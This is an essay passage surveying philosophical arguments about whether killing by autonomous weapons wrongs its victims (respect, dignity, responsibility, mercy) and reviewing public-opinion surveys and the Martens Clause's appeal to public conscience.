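The tool view also creates a problem for defenders of the weapons, who argue that the robot can't make the killing worse because a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. But an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon doesn't fire the missile. Sparrow points out that if the robot is her tool, it is her means of killing, and people can ask whether that means is acceptable.

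### Mines, shells and a sniper who feels nothing

Two of Skerker's co-authors, Jenkins and Purves, had already called the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016). Comparing autonomous weapons with familiar ways of killing is a good test of this claim.

A landmine kills whoever steps on it. When a soldier buries it, it isn't yet determined who that will be, so nobody has decided that the victim should die. Many people feel uneasy about mines, and Sparrow suspects that comparing them with robots may make people more uncomfortable with mines. But mines have a more obvious fault: they can't distinguish a soldier from a child. A mine that went off only under enemy tanks would lack this fault. It seems much less troubling, though nobody chooses which tank crew it kills either.

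Leveringhaus's gunner, who shells enemy positions without knowing whom he will hit, is a harder case for Sparrow. The gunner has decided to kill the soldiers at those positions because they are enemy soldiers. If that counts as a decision about each man who dies, then an officer who launches an autonomous weapon against enemy artillery has also made a decision about each crew. If not, much of the killing in modern war is disrespectful, and the objection has little to do with robots.

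An opponent of the weapons could reply that the gunner leaves the choice of victims to chance, while the officer leaves it to a machine that sorts people. Drawing lots can treat people as equals because it ranks nobody. A weapon that examines several men and attacks one has ranked them, perhaps on grounds that no human has considered. This seems a good reason to find some autonomous weapons worse than shells, but it doesn't apply to the desert strike, in which the weapon recognised a vehicle and killed everyone inside.

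The third test case is a sniper who feels nothing. He watches an enemy officer, judges that the man is directing fire, and shoots him. If he has shown the officer as much respect as any other soldier would, then respect in killing requires judgement but not feeling, and a machine's lack of compassion isn't what makes it disrespectful. If he hasn't, then many professional soldiers also kill without respect. Bigman and Gray's results for the colonel suggest that people care about both judgement and feeling.

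### Dignity and death by algorithm

Other critics argue that killing by machine violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that dignity protects people from arbitrary death. Haiden reports that Heyns considered a killing arbitrary unless a person has considered whether force is necessary in that case and has "signed off" on it. Machines can't do this, because they don't understand what it means to take a life. Peter Asaro, another early critic, argues that respect for dignity requires active recognition of the target's humanity, which a machine cannot give.

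The critics object to how the weapon selects its victims. Renic and Schwarz, whom Haiden also quotes, locate the wrong in "the moral character of the targeting process", which turns a person into data for a machine to process. The reply that few deaths in war are dignified therefore misses their point, even though a man who bleeds to death in a ditch after a bombardment has not died better than one whom a robot shot cleanly. The gunner is again the more serious problem for Heyns, because he didn't consider the particular case of the man he killed.

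Haiden doubts that the real objection to killing by machine is that machines don't think. He imagines a weapon that deliberates at length about human life and risks its own destruction to avoid killing. It would give its targets more thought than an exhausted soldier does. He suggests that anyone who still objects must be objecting to its lack of consciousness. It can't see the victim as someone with a point of view, and it doesn't have to live with what it has done.

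Haiden isn't convinced that this violates dignity either. He compares the weapon to a critic with no appreciation of music whom a newspaper sends to review a piano recital. The pianist might feel insulted, or might be glad that such a widely read critic had come, so the meaning of the newspaper's choice depends on which aspect of it people focus on. The comparison supports the opponents more than Haiden allows. The pianist has good grounds for complaint because appreciating music is part of a critic's job, and the two sides disagree about whether appreciating life is part of the job of deciding who dies.

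Heyns also feared that armies able to kill at the push of a button would come to think of their enemies as vermin. Haiden calls this speculative and suggests that governments could guard against it by counting every death and making those who launch the weapons justify it. The fear is about how people will change, so it supports outcome-dependent opposition rather than the claim that each killing by machine is wrong.

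### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins reject Sparrow's argument but make a different one with Bradley Strawser. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) argues that it would be wrong to deploy even a machine whose moral decisions were as good as a human's, because anyone who makes decisions about life and death should act for the right reasons. On this view, acting for a reason requires attitudes such as belief and desire, which machines lack, so a machine can't act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing.

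Purves and colleagues support this with the case of a sociopathic soldier. He joins an army defending his country against invasion and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He obeys all the rules of war, but only because he likes following orders, and he fights well because other people's suffering doesn't move him. They think that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine.

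The argument invites comparison with soldiers who act for bad reasons. Skerker and colleagues accept that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, so it will never kill out of racial hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) concludes that such a machine is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons. Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, doubts that soldiers often act for the right reasons, since most let their government decide whether the war is worth killing for. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) also rejects the argument.

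The sociopath may trouble people for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whose objections Arandjelović discusses, points out that the sociopath is a flawed man whom his superiors restrain. People may worry about what he would do under worse superiors, or after the war. The machine in the argument has no such flaw, because Purves and colleagues assume that it decides well.

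A man killed out of racial hatred can complain that his killer despised him, but a man killed by a machine has no such complaint against it, because a machine can no more feel contempt than a rockfall can. If anybody has insulted him, it is the person who sent the machine, and the question is then whether that person acted for the right reasons.

Driverless cars pose a problem for the argument. A car whose brakes fail may have to steer towards one person or another, and it can't make that choice for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues reply that cars exist to carry people safely and would rarely make lethal decisions, while autonomous weapons would make them constantly and by design. They add that if the argument counts against driverless cars, they can accept that, because any machine that makes such serious decisions should meet a high standard.

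In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) calls this a double standard. He argues that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so a comparison of the weapons with cars should count only accidental civilian deaths, where the difference is small. But Purves and colleagues claim that even a legitimate target should be killed for the right reasons, so Dombrovszki can't leave out the soldiers without assuming that this claim is false. He is more convincing when he says that an army might also use the weapons to protect civilians and end a war sooner. He adds that soldiers act under orders, so it may be enough for the commander to have the right intention.

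The argument does seem to count against driverless cars, but only slightly. Purves and colleagues say that there is a strong reason against using even autonomous weapons, but that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Preventing many crashes would easily outweigh the objection to a car that rarely has to choose a victim. The argument has a stranger consequence for mines. Purves and colleagues concede that a mine able to recognise soldiers and spare children would face an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They think the ability to spare children would still count in its favour, but it is hard to believe that this ability introduces a new wrong at all.

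### A bargain between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues propose a different source for the aversion. People ordinarily have a right not to be attacked, so something must explain why soldiers don't wrong the enemies they shoot. On their account, someone who volunteers for an army gives up this right, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return gains permission to attack them.

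They argue that people can give up rights only to someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding other people's rights and being able to hold back out of respect for them. In their view, an autonomous weapon can no more do this than a toaster can, so it has no permission to attack anyone, and an officer who has that permission can't pass it on to the weapon. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her financial records has not agreed to his sending them to another firm, and an executive can't hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

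This argument doesn't depend on what the killer feels, and it distinguishes autonomous weapons from cruise missiles, because an officer chooses the missile's target. But it assumes that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal permission to kill, which many philosophers deny. Skerker and colleagues don't try to convince those philosophers. They say that people who accept this doctrine will feel the aversion whether or not the doctrine is true. If so, they have explained the aversion without justifying it. They also disclose that one of them doesn't feel that death by robot is worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

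Even if one accepts the doctrine, the example of the accountant can support the other side. A client who lets him see her finances has presumably agreed to his putting them in a spreadsheet. If an autonomous weapon is like the spreadsheet, the officer is using her own permission, not passing it on. So the bargain between soldiers does not settle Sparrow's problem of whether the weapon is a killer or a tool.

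### Saving lives as a form of respect

The best-known advocate of autonomous weapons, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, thinks they could fight more ethically than people do. In Sparrow's summary of his case, robots can take greater risks to confirm a target before firing, will have better sensors and combine information faster, and won't shoot out of fear or anger. Arkin claims only that they could do better than the average soldier, not that they would be perfect. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* finds this more plausible than it sounds, because of a 2006 study by the US Army Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. Soldiers in the study admitted to committing war crimes and to seeing others that they didn't report, and many didn't know what a war crime is.

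If Arkin is right, supporters of the weapons can appeal to dignity too. A civilian shot by a frightened soldier at a checkpoint has lost everything that dignity is supposed to protect. Jenkins and Purves argue that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with respect. The army's own soldiers matter as well. Strawser holds that nobody should order others to risk their lives for a good goal when a safer means would achieve it equally well. Purves and colleagues find the resulting case for autonomous weapons compelling, despite their objection.

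Sparrow thinks Arkin has set the wrong standard. Suppose soldiers deliberately or negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants. They can't excuse themselves by saying that others typically kill three, because they could have avoided killing the two. They should meet a standard of perfection, even if soldiers seldom do. In Sparrow's view, deploying a weapon that can't reasonably be expected to meet that standard is defensible only if nothing matters except the number of civilians killed.

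Some defenders answer that the civilians would choose the machines. According to one scholar Sparrow cites, people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did much more damage. Sparrow accepts such a preference may be rational but compares it to a choice made under threat. People who bear no responsibility for the war must say which weapon they would rather risk being killed by, and their answer does not justify using either.

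He is right that the civilians' preference doesn't excuse the danger to them. But a commander who has to send either soldiers or machines still has a reason to respect that preference. Nagel's test of what one could say to the victim seems to favour the machines. It would be hard to tell a dying civilian, "We had a weapon that was less likely to kill you, but we wanted a person to make the decision."

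The enemy soldier could object that nobody may violate his dignity for the civilian's benefit. Haiden mentions a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the armed forces may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because that would use the passengers as a means. So dignity can forbid a killing that saves lives. But the passengers were innocent, whereas the three soldiers in the desert are lawful targets whichever weapon kills them. To rely on the ruling, opponents of the weapons would first have to show that killing by machine wrongs the soldiers in a way that killing by the commander doesn't.

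### Who answers for the deaths

In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that nobody may wage war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He claimed that nobody can justly be held responsible for deaths caused by a sophisticated autonomous weapon, because neither the commander nor the programmers could predict what it would do, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Dombrovszki notes that programmers may not know they worked on a weapon, since an army could buy software written for driverless cars and install it in a fighting vehicle.

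Jenkins and Purves reply that if the weapon never made a mistake, it would be a mystery why it mattered that nobody could be blamed for its mistakes. This doesn't quite answer Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible for every death, including those of lawful targets. But in the desert case, the officer who sent the weapon to destroy enemy artillery can be responsible. If the families ask who killed the three soldiers, she can say that she did.

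The responsibility gap is more plausible when the weapon does something nobody intended, such as attacking a village. MacIntosh (2017) would hold accountable those who use a system to set harmful events in motion, whether the system is made up of agents or mere instruments. Unpredictability can even be a reason to blame them. A man who releases a tiger in a market can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whom it would bite. Burri likewise thinks a programmer who hides a weapon's unpredictability is reckless. Arandjelović objects that this is a different case, because someone knew about the danger.

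Some blame may still be missing. An officer who took a reasonable risk that ended in a massacre deserves less blame than one who ordered it, and perhaps nobody deserves much. A government could require officers to accept full responsibility in advance, but that would not make them guilty. Blame may also be missing after fatal accidents with driverless cars, and Dombrovszki observes that scholars who write about cars try to close this responsibility gap, while those who write about weapons tend to treat it as grounds for a ban. The gap is a good reason not to deploy weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, but it doesn't show that a predictable weapon wrongs the people it kills.

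### Mercy

The law of war allows soldiers to kill enemies who have not surrendered, but it doesn't require them to shoot whenever they can. Suppose a sniper has an enemy soldier in his sights, sees him washing a shirt, and lets him live. A machine with orders to attack lawful targets would have fired. Heyns and others object that the people an autonomous weapon attacks cannot appeal to its humanity and ask it to spare them.

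Haiden answers that engineers could program a weapon to hold its fire when people throw down their arms. Surrendering to it might be safer and less degrading than surrendering to angry soldiers, who may torture or kill their prisoners. This is a good answer about surrender, but armies must accept surrender anyway, whereas mercy means sparing someone they may lawfully kill. Engineers could also program the weapon to spare soldiers who are washing shirts, but they would be exempting a whole category in advance, and nobody would have looked at the man and changed their mind.

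It is less clear that the victim has a right to the possibility of mercy. Nobody is owed mercy, so a soldier who dies without it has lost nothing he could have demanded. Cruise missiles can't show mercy either. And a sniper who can be merciful can also be cruel, or spare only people who remind him of his brother. Burri holds that when the soldier who fires faces little risk, the morally best way to kill an enemy who is in the wrong is with empathy and for the right reasons. That may well be true, but a killing that falls short of the best need not be a wrong. Still, the commander in the desert could have looked at the three men and held back, which is a real difference between the two strikes.

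### What respect forbids

In reply to the claim that machines can't replace human moral judgement, Burri says that a weapon doesn't have to be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. Her reply also shows how far the argument about respect holds. An officer might send a weapon to sink enemy warships in waters with no civilian traffic. The officer doesn't know which sailors will die, but has decided that the crews of those ships may be killed, for a reason that applies to every one of them. Anyone who accepts the gunner's use of a shell should also accept the officer's use of this weapon.

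The officer can't do the same in a town. Sparrow points out that in many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that a badly wounded soldier can look just like one lying in ambush. Whether a particular man is a legitimate target depends on details the officer cannot know in advance, so someone has to judge them at the time. If only the weapon assesses them, no human has decided that this man did anything to make himself a target. If he could ask why he was attacked, the officer could say only that the software had classified him as a fighter. He would have a complaint even if the classification was correct, because nobody had considered whether he, in particular, should die.

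Only this version of Nagel's argument holds up. It rules out any weapon, however accurate, that itself determines which people in a mixed population are fighters. It also rules out some strikes that a human formally approves, because the tired analyst who approves whatever the software recommends has not considered the people targeted. But it doesn't rule out the desert strike if an officer first made sure that no civilians were in the area and decided that enemy artillery there should be destroyed. People who find that strike abhorrent need another reason, such as the lost chance of mercy or the insult that Sparrow thinks it conveys.

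Even in the town, the prohibition may not be absolute. Purves and colleagues would let saving enough lives outweigh their objection. Nagel is stricter. He thinks extreme circumstances can leave someone no choice but to do something terrible, but he denies that this makes it all right. On his view, a commander who sent machines into the town because soldiers would have killed hundreds more civilians might have had no better option, but would still have wronged the people whom nobody considered.

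Sparrow has since returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited: From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*. The title's shift from weapons to whole operations matters to the desert case, because the strike is acceptable only if a human decided what the weapon should attack, where and why. If software had planned the whole operation, including the area, the kind of target and the time of launch, an officer who merely approved the plan could not honestly say that she had decided those three men should die.

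## Public opposition to autonomous weapons and the weight it carries

If sending a robot to kill someone insults him, that may be only because people see it as an insult. So it matters how many people object to autonomous weapons, and what they object to.

### Two polls

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who found an "ugh" factor in Americans' written comments, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,000 Americans about robotic weapons that can "independently make targeting and firing decisions without humans in the loop". Of those surveyed, 39% strongly opposed the weapons and 16% somewhat opposed them. According to Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), 10% strongly favoured them, 16% somewhat favoured them and 18% were not sure. In answer to a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

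Many unsure respondents leaned towards caution in their written comments. One mentioned "too much room for error" and "the terminator in real life". Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, who know war best and might gain most from machines that fight in their place. But a representative sample of 1,000 people includes very few active-duty troops, so a larger survey is needed to confirm this finding.

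Supporters of autonomous weapons mostly hoped to protect American troops. According to Good Authority, a political science website, few mentioned foreign civilians, and almost nobody suggested that the weapons might reduce war crimes. Respondents had hardly considered Arkin's argument that machines could fight more ethically than soldiers, so we can't tell from their answers whether it would change their minds.

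Ipsos, another polling company, asked about reasons more directly in a cross-national survey it ran for Human Rights Watch between November 2020 and January 2021. Of all respondents, 61.3% opposed the use of autonomous weapons (41.9% strongly and 19.4% somewhat). Of these opponents, 66.2%, or about 41% of everyone surveyed, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill".

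This 41% probably includes many people whose opposition is not wholly principled. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) report that about 53% of opponents also said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures. The figures add up to far more than 100%, so opponents must have been able to choose several reasons. At least 8% of opponents chose both the moral line and technical failure, and the true share may be much larger.

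The philosopher Richard Dean warns against assuming that people who oppose autonomous weapons are revolted by them. They may think the technology isn't good enough, be pacifists, or worry that rich armies would gain a greater advantage over poor ones. Dean wrongly says that Carpenter didn't ask for reasons, but several of the written answers she collected support his warning because they concern errors or corrupt leaders. He also thinks the answer about a moral line comes close to saying that the weapons are wrong because they are wrong, though he accepts that people who feel revulsion might well choose it.

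### Whether accuracy changes people's minds

Experimenters can test whether opposition is principled or depends on outcomes by changing what people believe about the weapon's performance. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios. Opposition weakened substantially when people read that autonomous weapons would be more useful to the military than the alternatives. But a person can accept a weapon because her country needs it and still find it repugnant.

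Rosendorf and colleagues tested accuracy instead of usefulness. In June 2022 they told 999 Americans about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between two drones. A human pilot controls one remotely and decides what to hit, while a computer program makes that decision for the other. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

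Only 7% of participants who were told nothing more about the risk of a mistake preferred the autonomous drone. Others read figures from previous operations. When the figures gave both drones the same risk, the odds of choosing the autonomous one (the number of people who chose it divided by the number who didn't) were twice as high as in the first group. When the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to hit civilians, the odds were ten times as high as when the risks were equal. A larger safety advantage made no reliable further difference. Applied to the initial 7%, these ratios imply that about 13% chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal, about 61% when it was slightly safer, and about two-thirds when it was much safer.

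Most of the opposition in this scenario depended on the outcome, since most people did not choose the human pilot when he was more likely to kill civilians by mistake. The group that read about equal risks comes closest to the desert case, and nearly nine in ten of them preferred the pilot. Their answers show how common the preference is but not how strong, because choosing the pilot put no more civilians at risk. Someone who slightly preferred him would give the same answer as someone horrified by the program.

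About a third of participants still wanted the pilot even when his drone was much more dangerous to civilians. Bigman and Gray found a similar minority who still preferred a less reliable doctor. These people may have opposed the machine on principle or doubted the figures. The researchers checked whether participants remembered the risk, but participants could have remembered it without believing it.

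Without figures, people tend to assume that the machine is less accurate. A group of 300 other Americans estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. But even those who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the pilot, so beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the preference. Some participants in the main experiment gave reasons unrelated to accuracy, including one who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

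The researchers also tested whether responsibility matters by telling one group that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not make the autonomous drone more popular. If people were mainly angry that nobody would answer for the decision, as Bridewell and colleagues suspect about software in moral roles, the promise should have helped. But the test was weak because the officers would have been accountable whichever drone the commander chose. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it.

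A month later, Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed 836 of the original participants again, this time about dignity. They asked how far participants agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also asked whether a prison's plan to introduce an autonomous execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is partly because the questions overlap with the choice, since believing that only humans should kill humans is almost the same as preferring the pilot. Many people with these concerns seemed willing to set them aside when the autonomous drone was even modestly safer.

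These results don't reflect only American attitudes or hatred of terrorists. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the same researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran another experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, though Chinese participants were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

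Opposition can depend on outcomes and still be a matter of conscience. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish how strongly someone holds an attitude as a moral conviction from whether that attitude concerns the weapon itself or its results. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who would ban autonomous weapons to protect children, but would demand them if they protected children better, has a firm moral conviction in both cases. So even the people in the Ipsos survey who sincerely thought the weapons would cross a moral line might have accepted a weapon that saved lives.

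### How far the principle extends

By 2026 armies were using AI for much more than autonomous weapons, and *Beyond Killer Robots* compares attitudes to several of these uses. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not, and each group ranged from software that advises people to systems that act alone. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements of principle. The table gives average answers from three of the countries.

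| Statement or use | Germany | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.13 |
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
| A defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

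The last of these was the least popular use in all nine countries, but it scored below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. This is hard to reconcile with the first row. Germans overwhelmingly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet on average they rated a machine that does so as slightly more appropriate than inappropriate.

Some respondents may not have seen the system as deciding about life and death, because "enemy units" could mean missiles or empty vehicles and the word "defence" suggests protection. Others may accept the principle but make exceptions when they picture an attack on their own country. In either case, far fewer people would reject a particular weapon than agree with a sweeping principle.

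Principled opposition had almost no relationship with average support for the six uses. After allowing for other attitudes, people whose principled opposition was one standard deviation stronger rated the uses only 0.02 points lower. People whose belief that AI is good for society was one standard deviation stronger rated them 0.63 points higher. Willingness to use military force in general also predicted support.

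Principled opposition mattered more for the system that destroys enemy units by itself, where a one standard deviation increase in opposition lowered the rating by 0.17 points. This is still a surprisingly small effect for a principle that condemns exactly this kind of system. One reason may be that nearly everyone claimed to hold the principle, so agreement varied too little to explain much. Some people also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would hide part of the effect because all three statements of principle were worded in the same direction. This habit might also help explain the odd result that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest instead that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does.

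Principled opposition is almost entirely limited to weapons that kill on their own. Most people accept software that picks targets as long as a human gives the order. But if respect requires someone to consider the people under attack, a strike that a tired analyst approves from a list can be worse than a fully autonomous attack on warships in an otherwise empty sea. Public reaction would then be a poor guide to where respect is missing, because people react strongly to the absence of a human and much less to what the human does.

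### Respect as a convention

Sparrow thinks that public revulsion at autonomous weapons could give armies a reason not to use them, even if people aren't responding to a wrong that exists independently of their feelings. He thinks this could be true even if such a weapon is only an officer's tool and not itself the killer. He starts from Nagel's concession that convention partly determines what respect requires.

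Sparrow's main example is the treatment of the dead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the enemy no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, and their views may change, though Sparrow thinks the duty to respect even an enemy's body goes deeper than these differences. He argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar contempt, treating the victim "like vermin". The officer who sends the robot may feel no contempt, just as a tourist may make an obscene gesture without knowing what it means, but unlike the tourist, she knows how people understand what she is doing.

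Sparrow can use this argument to answer those who want to see how the weapons perform before banning them. He objects to the use of the weapons, not to their effects, so a record of accurate strikes would not remove the insult, just as careful surgery would not excuse mutilating a corpse.

He admits that there is something unsettling about using a convention to place weapons in the legal category of *mala in se*, or things evil in themselves, because people are supposed to recognise such evils without any law. But he points out that many people once considered chemical weapons legitimate and changed their minds only after a long argument. He thinks that if the campaign against autonomous weapons succeeds, people will say it recognised a truth that was there all along. This doesn't fit well with the rest of his argument, because if shared attitudes help to make the weapons disrespectful, campaigners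 who spread those attitudes are partly creating the wrong they claim to have discovered.

The evidence for the convention is also thin. Sparrow cites Carpenter's survey and says its most plausible interpretation is that people see killing by robot as profoundly disrespectful. The later experiments suggest that many respondents were thinking about mistakes. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked Americans to compare the two drones directly, 41% said it was less ethical for the computer program to kill someone than for the pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Perhaps they took dignity to mean the manner of death, which is the same if both drones fire the same missile. A better way to test Sparrow's claim would be to ask people what an army expresses about its enemies by sending a robot to kill them.

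It is also unclear whose conventions count. An American officer might send an autonomous weapon against soldiers whose country regards such weapons as an ordinary way to fight. If American attitudes decide whether this is an insult, she insults people who would not recognise it as one. If the soldiers' own attitudes decide, a survey of Americans cannot show whether the strike is disrespectful, and the same strike could be disrespectful to one army and acceptable to another. Desecration raises the same problem, but nearly every society forbids some treatment of the dead, and armies usually have no reason to treat bodies in ways that only some societies forbid.

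### How much a convention weighs

Dean grants for the sake of argument that revulsion is widespread and asks what would follow. He reconstructs Sparrow's argument in three steps.

1. If an action violates conventions about respect, that is a moral reason not to do it.
2. Developing and using autonomous weapons violates such conventions, which require a person to acknowledge the life that he or she is taking. The public's revulsion is evidence of this.
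3. So there is a moral reason not to develop or use the weapons.

Jenkins and Purves see no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones, so they would resist the first step. Dean quotes their view that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it. But they add that many things sway public opinion and only some of them are related to moral truth, so ethicists should not treat public opinion as decisive unless they can also find a robust moral distinction.

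Dean imagines a case that supports them. A nation at war asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent, because its traditions hold that only people of its own race are worthy opponents. The enemy has no reason to comply, even if the request is sincere and the nation would find a refusal insulting.

In Dean's second case, a nation asks its enemy not to use ammunition containing copper because it believes copper contaminates the soul. The belief may be pure superstition. But if copper-free ammunition is available and works just as well, Dean thinks the enemy has some moral reason to use it. So a convention can deserve respect even when there is no independent reason for it.

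The racist request fails because complying with it would insult the enemy's own soldiers, whereas avoiding copper insults nobody. The aversion to autonomous weapons is more like the aversion to copper in this respect, because a machine can't be insulted when an army leaves it at home. Jenkins and Purves therefore go too far if they mean that an aversion counts only when a sound moral distinction supports it. Their demand makes more sense once complying with an aversion leads to deaths.

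Dean thinks that the reason is real but usually weak. Many philosophers, following Kant, base morality on respect for persons. Dean distinguishes this basic respect from the symbolic respect that people show by following conventions. Symbolic respect matters because persons matter, so people should break a convention when following it would harm someone. A polite visitor follows a local custom against touching strangers with the left hand, but uses both hands to pull somebody from a burning car. An army should likewise break a convention against copper ammunition if using copper would end a war much sooner. Dean concludes that the objection to autonomous weapons based on convention does not obviously outweigh saving lives or defending a country against an unjust attack.

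Dean seems to change the argument slightly when he says that flouting a convention disrespects the people who hold it, because it implies their feelings don't matter. Sparrow is mainly concerned with the person the robot kills. Insulting a dying man seems worse than disregarding the feelings of people who answer surveys at home, and mutilating a corpse is far worse than using the wrong hand. So the reason to respect the convention may be stronger than Dean's examples suggest.

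But even the rule against mutilating corpses can be broken to save lives. Suppose a dead soldier has swallowed a capsule containing a map of a minefield, and a village will be safe only if someone cuts him open to get it. Most people would think the enemy's doctor should do it, as respectfully as he can. Armies can treat the ban on mutilation as close to absolute partly because mutilation almost never saves anybody. Nobody can promise that autonomous weapons would save so few lives. If they killed fewer civilians, banning them would lead to deaths they could have prevented.

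In the desert case, there is no reason against favouring the commander, because both strikes kill the same three men and spare everyone else. Even a weak reason is therefore enough to favour her. It would not be enough if her radio link failed while the artillery was about to fire on a town.

### If people get used to the weapons

Sparrow accepts that an insult based on a convention lasts only as long as the convention. He notes that if the campaign for a ban fails and autonomous weapons become a familiar part of war, public revulsion may fade, as it did with artillery and submarines, and his argument will no longer hold. He is less worried about robots becoming familiar in civilian life after a ban. He suspects that outrage at robots that kill humans would then grow, because people have reasons to maintain the distinction between "us" and "them".

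An army could therefore remove the objection by using the weapons until people stopped objecting. Using the weapons would wrong the first soldiers killed but not those killed after attitudes had changed, even though all of them died in the same way. Other conventions work like this too. A word that was a serious insult in one century can be harmless in the next, but the people who used it in the first century still insulted someone. If Sparrow is right, campaigners have a reason to seek a ban soon, because it would also protect the public attitude that justifies it.

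But people who recoil from the desert strike usually think they have noticed something wrong with it that would still be wrong if nobody noticed or minded. The argument from convention gives their reaction some moral weight without showing that this belief is true.

Polls can't yet show whether revulsion is fading. The 55% who opposed the weapons in Carpenter's survey and the 61% in the Ipsos survey came from different populations, and respondents to the 2026 survey rated statements and uses of AI on seven-point scales instead of saying whether they supported or opposed the weapons.

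### What the public conscience dictates

Public revulsion may also matter in law because of the Martens Clause, which campaigners invoke against the weapons. A later version of the clause, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions of 1977, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". It protects combatants as well as civilians, so it covers the three soldiers in the desert.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. On a narrow reading, it only prevents a government from arguing that armies may do whatever no treaty forbids. On a broad reading, a weapon that violates the public conscience is illegal even without a treaty. Campaigners need the broad reading to claim that autonomous weapons are already unlawful, but they can ask for a new treaty without it. As Rosendorf and colleagues note, appeals to public conscience have helped drive negotiations over other weapons.

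Even if lawyers agreed on the broad reading, they would still have to find out what the public conscience dictates. Carpenter and Horowitz argued about this. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter explained that she ran her survey to test whether revulsion was as widespread as Human Rights Watch claimed. She found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons. Horowitz's scenarios made the public look less hostile, but Carpenter objected that he had chosen scenarios that favoured the weapons.

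In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz rejected the charge of bias. He argued that a bare question about autonomous weapons mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, so someone who opposes all weapons counts as an opponent of autonomous ones. He also doubted that open-ended questions solve the problem, because many people have no settled opinion and moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words.

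His last point can also count against his own method. If people can't easily explain their moral attitudes, someone who drops her objection after reading about a weapon's advantages may have run out of arguments without changing her mind. But conscience involves more than a first reaction, and a person who consults hers about a weapon would normally want to know whether it kills more civilians than the alternative. Carpenter's question didn't include that information. It is reasonable to run an experiment that provides it before asking people what they think, provided that they also see the arguments against the weapon.

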